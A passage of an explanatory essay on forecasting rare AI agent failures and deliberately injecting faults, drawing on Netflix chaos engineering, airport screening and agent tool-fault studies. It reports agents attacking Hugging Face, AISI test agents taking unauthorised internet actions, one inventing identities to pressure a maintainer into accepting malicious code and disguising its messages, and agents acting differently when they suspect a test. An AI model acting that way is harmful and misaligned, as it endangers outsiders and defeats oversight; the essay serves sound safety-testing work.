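Nearly all these results concern single replies, but Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps. They believe this was its first use outside language-model behaviour. About 0.15% of the layouts had many traps. A test of 96 layouts would usually contain none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 would contain about three, so the forecast was too low, as they intended.

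The researchers then trained the agent to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split the training layouts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measured the forecast's error, and adjusted the agent to reduce it. The forecast's squared error on new layouts fell by a factor of 14, and the agent's worst performance improved. But the researchers could calculate exactly how well the agent would do on each layout, which nobody can do for an agent that uses a terminal and an email account.

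Importance sampling also gets harder as tasks get longer, because the corrections for each step multiply. If the original model is 90% as likely as the altered one to take each of 200 steps, the combined correction is less than one in a billion. Small differences between runs then produce large differences in the estimate. Angell and colleagues give the formula for multi-turn conversations but leave the experiments to future work.

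A realistic test must also include the effects of the agent's actions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents that caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. The simulation made up a response whenever a tool would have changed something, so it did not test side effects. It could show that an agent had asked to delete a volume, but not that deleting the volume would also delete the backups.

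Communication between agents creates another problem, because both the rule of three and the forecast treat tasks as independent. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. A thousand tests of agents working alone would reveal little about how agents affect each other.

### Why a new kind of failure escapes the forecast

The method works only if the behaviour has already been named, the test queries are drawn the same way as real ones, and the tail of the distribution keeps its shape beyond the test. A developer can at least approximate these conditions for a familiar failure, such as leaking bank details, but all three may fail to hold for a new kind of severe failure.

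The requirement to name a failure in advance is the easiest to relax. OpenAI could hardly have named "attacking Hugging Face to learn how a scorer works" beforehand, but it could have measured the chance that an agent would touch any system outside its exercise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) relaxes the requirement further by giving a new model the openings of past conversations and auditing its replies. The auditors don't have to anticipate every failure, but they still have to recognise failures in the replies.

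The need for representative tests is harder to get around. Scoring the agent on thousands of inboxes as small as Summer Yue's test inbox would not have predicted what happened in her full one. Past conversations are similarly limited as tests, because people give a more capable agent new jobs and wider access.

Suppose one task in 20,000 is of an unfamiliar kind on which the agent fails half the time. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 95% chance of including none of them, while 100,000 tasks in real use would include about five and produce two or three severe failures. The line would describe only the familiar tasks, and fitting a better curve wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no forecaster given only the common ones can predict the rest.

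The riskiest test queries in effect take the place of small failures. Like misdirected catalogues, they are informative only if they share a cause with the severe failure. The method would also miss an agent that behaves badly only when it has a real chance of succeeding, unless the test offered it a convincing opportunity.

### Whether a forecast can prompt a repair

When the forecast does apply, it can help engineers find failures to study before anyone is hurt. The wholesaler could draw 300 replies to the test email with a 1% chance of a leak, and would have a 95% chance of getting at least one leak to study. Forecasts can also guide the search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should write the test queries. They chose correctly in 63% of cases overall, and in 79% of cases where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

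The repair must work on queries other than the ones that revealed the problem. If the developer trains the agent only on the ten riskiest emails, the forecast will improve even if similar emails remain dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum found a more extreme case when they trained a model to make its forecast accurate without also requiring it to become safer. The forecast error fell, but the highest chance that the model would reveal a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They recommend checking a repaired model with measurements not used in its training.

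A forecast will probably persuade fewer people than an incident does. NASA and OpenAI both carried on despite anomalies that their staff had seen. A forecast has no victim, and a manager who wants to release the model can always point to the forecast's margin of error. It would help to decide beforehand what forecast rate of severe failures would delay a release. If that limit is one in ten years and the forecast is one a week, an error of a factor of six is tolerable.

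*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that developers could also build trust by publishing forecasts and comparing them with what happens after release. This works best for failures that are common enough to count. If the wholesaler's developer predicts 50 misdirected emails per million and observes 45, that is good evidence that its forecasts of misdirected emails are reliable. It is much weaker evidence for a forecast of one severe failure per billion tasks, which nobody can check until the agents have done several billion tasks.

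## Chaos Monkey and planted X-ray images: causing failures on purpose

A company can use a forecast to estimate how often to expect a failure, but a forecast gives nobody practice in dealing with one. To get that practice, the company can use fault injection, in which engineers cause a fault on purpose, under limits, and watch how the system and the people in charge of it respond. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which studies communication between agents, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe for engineers to wait for them in live use. If a company's agent hardly ever fails, nearly every fault is too rare to wait for. Whether fault injection can replace the missing warnings depends on what the company would have used them for.

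### Shutting down servers at Netflix

Netflix runs its service on thousands of servers rented from Amazon, and any of them can fail at any time. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a Netflix program called Chaos Monkey, which picks servers at random and shuts them down while customers are using them. It runs only in working hours, so that engineers are there if something goes wrong. Because any server might be shut down, Netflix's engineers now routinely write software that can keep working after losing one. A bigger exercise, Chaos Kong, simulates the loss of a whole Amazon region about once a month.

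Chaos engineering, the method that grew out of this, uses controlled experiments. Engineers choose a measure of normal operation. At Netflix, it is the number of users who start a video each second. They predict that this number will hold steady despite a particular fault, introduce the fault for a small group of users, and compare that group with a similar group without the fault. For example, they might switch off the service that records where each viewer stopped watching. Viewers should lose their place but still be able to watch. If fewer of them start a video than in the other group, the engineers have found a weakness to repair.

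Netflix also limits the damage its experiments can do. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains that experiments run only on weekdays from nine to five and stop automatically if too many customers have trouble. All the experiments running at once may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in a region.

One of their reasons for experimenting is that backup arrangements run much less often than the normal path, so engineers have less confidence in them. This problem gets worse as the main system becomes more reliable. The 2017 article also cites a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors. If that is typical, small errors and disasters in such systems often share a cause, and engineers can learn about disasters by triggering small errors.

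Amazon gave Netflix a real test in September 2014, when it restarted about 10% of its servers to fix a security flaw. InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014) reports that the restart affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and that 22 of them did not come back online. Netflix's software detected and replaced all 22 with little human help, and the service stayed up. Netflix had begun using Chaos Monkey on its databases a year earlier, and developed that software afterward. A manager said the biggest obstacle to using Chaos Monkey on the databases had been psychological.

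A year later, several well-known companies lost hours of operation in an Amazon outage, while Netflix lost only minutes, according to Cameron (2018), in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule*. Both articles credit the exercises, but neither can show what would have happened without them. Netflix also kept three copies of its data, and in 2014 it knew about the restart in advance. Still, the replacement software clearly helped, even though Netflix had practised losing a third of its machines at once but never a tenth of them one by one over several days.

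### Why people miss what they rarely see

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about people in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to step in when it fails, so the more reliable it is, the less practice that person gets. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also noted that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

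Airport screeners have this problem because hardly any bags contain a weapon. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and security officers also miss more when targets are rare.

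Wolfe's result suggests that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, contrary to the possibility raised in an earlier section that they might become more alert. People would find 465 targets in 1,000 images that contain 500, but only seven in 1,000 images that contain ten, so making targets 50 times rarer makes discoveries 66 times rarer. In the earlier model's terms, r falls along with p. One reason, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, is that people become more reluctant to say that a target is present. They also decide faster that there is none, and look at fewer objects in each image.

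Airports try to counter this with software that adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it.

The laboratory evidence for this kind of remedy is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe's group tried. Adding common targets to help people find rare ones did not work. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. For breast X-rays, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not help people find more cancers than having two people check each image. Neither result comes from an airport checkpoint, so planted images of weapons may work better there than these experiments suggest.

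Planted images may also be too rare to keep screeners alert. If an airport plants a weapon image in 2% of bags, targets are still rare enough for screeners to miss many. Planting one in every second bag might restore their attention, but it would hold up the queue.

Planted images are more clearly useful for measuring performance. The airport knows how many it planted, so it can work out what share a screener misses, which it can't do for real weapons. The dangerous command that Anthropic slipped into testers' permission requests worked the same way. Without it, Anthropic would have seen only that users approve nearly everything.

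Frequent drills can also lead people to mistake a real threat for a drill. If planted guns far outnumber real ones, a screener who sees a gun has good reason to think it is planted. If California's account of the network scanning is right, OpenAI's staff made this kind of mistake in June 2026.

### Planting faults in an agent's tools

Agents also miss problems that nothing draws attention to. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool was set to go wrong once. A loud fault produced an error message, such as for a tool that had timed out or was no longer available. A quiet fault returned a plausible but false value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

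The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so even the 58.8% probably overstates how well they recognised false data. Kraishan judged this from what the agents wrote, which would miss an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it. When Kraishan told two of the models to check every result, they did no better.

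Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found much larger effects on whether agents finished their tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of them when its tools worked and about 6% when a tool silently returned false data. Warning it about tool failures in the prompt raised the 6% to between 25% and 28%. Kraishan's quiet faults barely changed the final state of the system the agent was working on, but that measure misses errors that leave the state unchanged, such as reading a false number and reporting it to the user.

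Zhu and colleagues found that fault tolerance improved with model size, but 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task performance. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) compared two open models from OpenAI, one about six times the size of the other. They based their mix of faults on problem reports at 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools for agents. The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. Two models are a small sample, and the public reports probably contain too many persistent faults, which are the easiest to report.

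If agents improve quickly at ordinary tasks and slowly at handling faults, everyday failures will decline faster than failures that begin with a fault. In the earlier model, warnings become scarce under that condition. A firm that tests its agent only while everything works would see it improve at ordinary tasks but miss its weakness in handling faults.

Some faults arise between the agent and the system it acts on. Suppose the bicycle wholesaler's agent pays a supplier and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and if it assumes the payment went through, the supplier may get nothing. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Xu (2026) simulated such crashes and repeated requests. Three simpler set-ups each repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while one with full safeguards never did. By the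 rule of three, zero repeats in 200 cases is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

Xu also switched off the safeguard that checks the outside system after a crash. The agent software still didn't repeat any actions, but in all 100 cases where a crash followed the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. So the wholesaler wouldn't pay twice, but it wouldn't know whether it had paid. The fully protected set-up handled only about a seventh as many actions in the same time as the least protected one.

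A big advantage of planted faults over natural failures is that engineers can repeat them exactly. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that changes one response the agent receives and keeps the rest the same. A developer can reproduce the failure, make a repair and run the identical fault again. Planted faults can also help train agents. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a 2025 study in which training on planted tool errors raised agents' recovery rate from about 24% to 90%. The errors came from an existing list, so the study provides little evidence about faults that aren't on it.

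### The UK tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provoked failures rather than planting them. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

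AISI had set the tests up to show the most the models could do, so it allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some instructions also contained mistakes that led agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, much like the impossible exercises in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

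The chance of failure in use is the chance that dangerous conditions arise, multiplied by the chance of failure when they do. AISI's figure of one in 12 is closer to the second number. Most people never give an agent a hacking challenge, let alone one that seems impossible, with the filters off, so the figure doesn't mean that one in 12 uses of a commercial agent ends this way.

Ten in 122 is a rough estimate even for those conditions. Nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no unauthorised actions in 44 runs in total. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

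These tests put outsiders at risk. The agents were active from 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July only because a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second tester disclosed similar attempts the same day, and that some attempts by the two testers' agents had succeeded.

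Netflix decides beforehand how many customers an experiment may affect, and monitors them while it runs. AISI, by contrast, had no monitoring designed for the evaluation and left the agents a route to other people's systems. It acknowledged that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. NASA made a similar mistake when it treated the shuttle's past flights as evidence that the next one was safe. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and introduced monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

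### An exercise for a firm whose agent rarely fails

The bicycle wholesaler could run a much safer test, but it would first have to choose a failure to plant. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests considering how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, and what the agent's tools allow it to do. Emailing a customer's bank details to the wrong person could do serious harm and can't be undone, and an agent that can send email could do it.

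Normal operation means that every statement goes to the right customer. The office predicts that this will still be true if the tool that looks up addresses returns the wrong one. To test this, it creates 40 fictional customers with email addresses that it controls and invented bank details. Over four weeks, it has the tool swap those customers' addresses while the agent does its usual work. If the agent misses a swap, the invented details arrive in the office's own mailbox. The exercise stops at once if a real customer's details are sent to the wrong address.

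Suppose the agent notices 24 of the 40 wrong addresses and a clerk who reviews outgoing mail catches four more. The office then adds a check that blocks an email if the customer number on the statement doesn't match the address, and repeats the test with the same 40 wrong addresses.

| What happened to the 40 wrong addresses | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent noticed | 24 | 24 |
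| The clerk noticed | 4 | 4 |
| The new check blocked the email | – | 11 |
| The statement went out | 12 | 1 |

To turn this into a rate, the office needs to know how often the tool really returns a wrong address. Suppose its records show one case in 50,000 emails and it sends 100,000 emails a year, which makes two wrong addresses a year. Before the repair, 30% of these would get through, or about one every 20 months. The exercise produced 12 such failures in four weeks. After the repair, one miss in 40 suggests one failure every 20 years, but it is also consistent with one every four years.

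The office can also use the 12 misdirected statements for practice. An hour after each one, it tells the clerk that a customer has complained, then times how long the clerk takes to stop the agent, find out what it sent and draft a warning to the people affected. Bainbridge thought operators of reliable systems would lack this kind of practice. The office should also plant a fault that the new check wasn't designed for, such as attaching the wrong statement to an email with the right address, because the check may catch only misdirected statements.

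### An agent that suspects a test

Any of these results can be misleading if the agent suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test transcripts, but the rate could be very different in another set-up.

How often agents suspect a test on average matters less than whether the planted fault itself makes them suspicious. Suppose an agent that finds an exposed password uses it 2% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If the agent is suspicious in 29% of runs, regardless of what happens in them, testers measure a rate of 1.4%, close to the true 2%. But if the password looks planted and makes the agent suspicious 95% of the time, they measure 0.1%.

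Suspicion could also make behaviour worse, because an agent that thinks the people it is deceiving are fictional has less reason to hold back. AISI could not tell when its agents understood they were acting in the real world, so its tests may have overstated what the same agents would knowingly do to real people.

Planting faults in ordinary work, as Netflix and airports do, gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested, but makes the faults more likely to affect real customers. The wholesaler's fictional customers are a compromise, though a capable agent might identify them because none of the 40 has ever bought a bicycle part.

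### Causes that nobody thought of

Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, but one injected fault can stand in for many causes. Netflix found that many problems, including faulty code and overloaded machines, affect the rest of the system by making a service slow or making it return errors. Injecting those two effects therefore tests the response to many causes at once. Similarly, Anthropic could test whether people would stop an agent from running a dangerous command without a theory of why it would run one. Injection can thus replace much of the practice, detection and recovery that natural failures provide, even for causes that nobody has identified.

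A firm can't use planted failures to discover a defect in its agent that nobody suspects. An office that plants a wrong address learns what happens next, but not whether the agent would ever choose a wrong address by itself. A full inbox probably caused the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, and nobody would have thought to plant one without already knowing what it could do. A tester who routinely pushed everything to its limit, including inbox size, might have found the problem by accident.

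Provoking failures, as AISI did, can bring more of this kind of news, because nobody scripts what the agent does. AISI said it had not anticipated how far the agents would go. But such a test covers only the situations the testers create, so natural failures remain valuable even to a firm that runs many exercises. The wholesaler should record its planted failures separately so that one unexplained misdirected email isn't lost among 40 planted ones.
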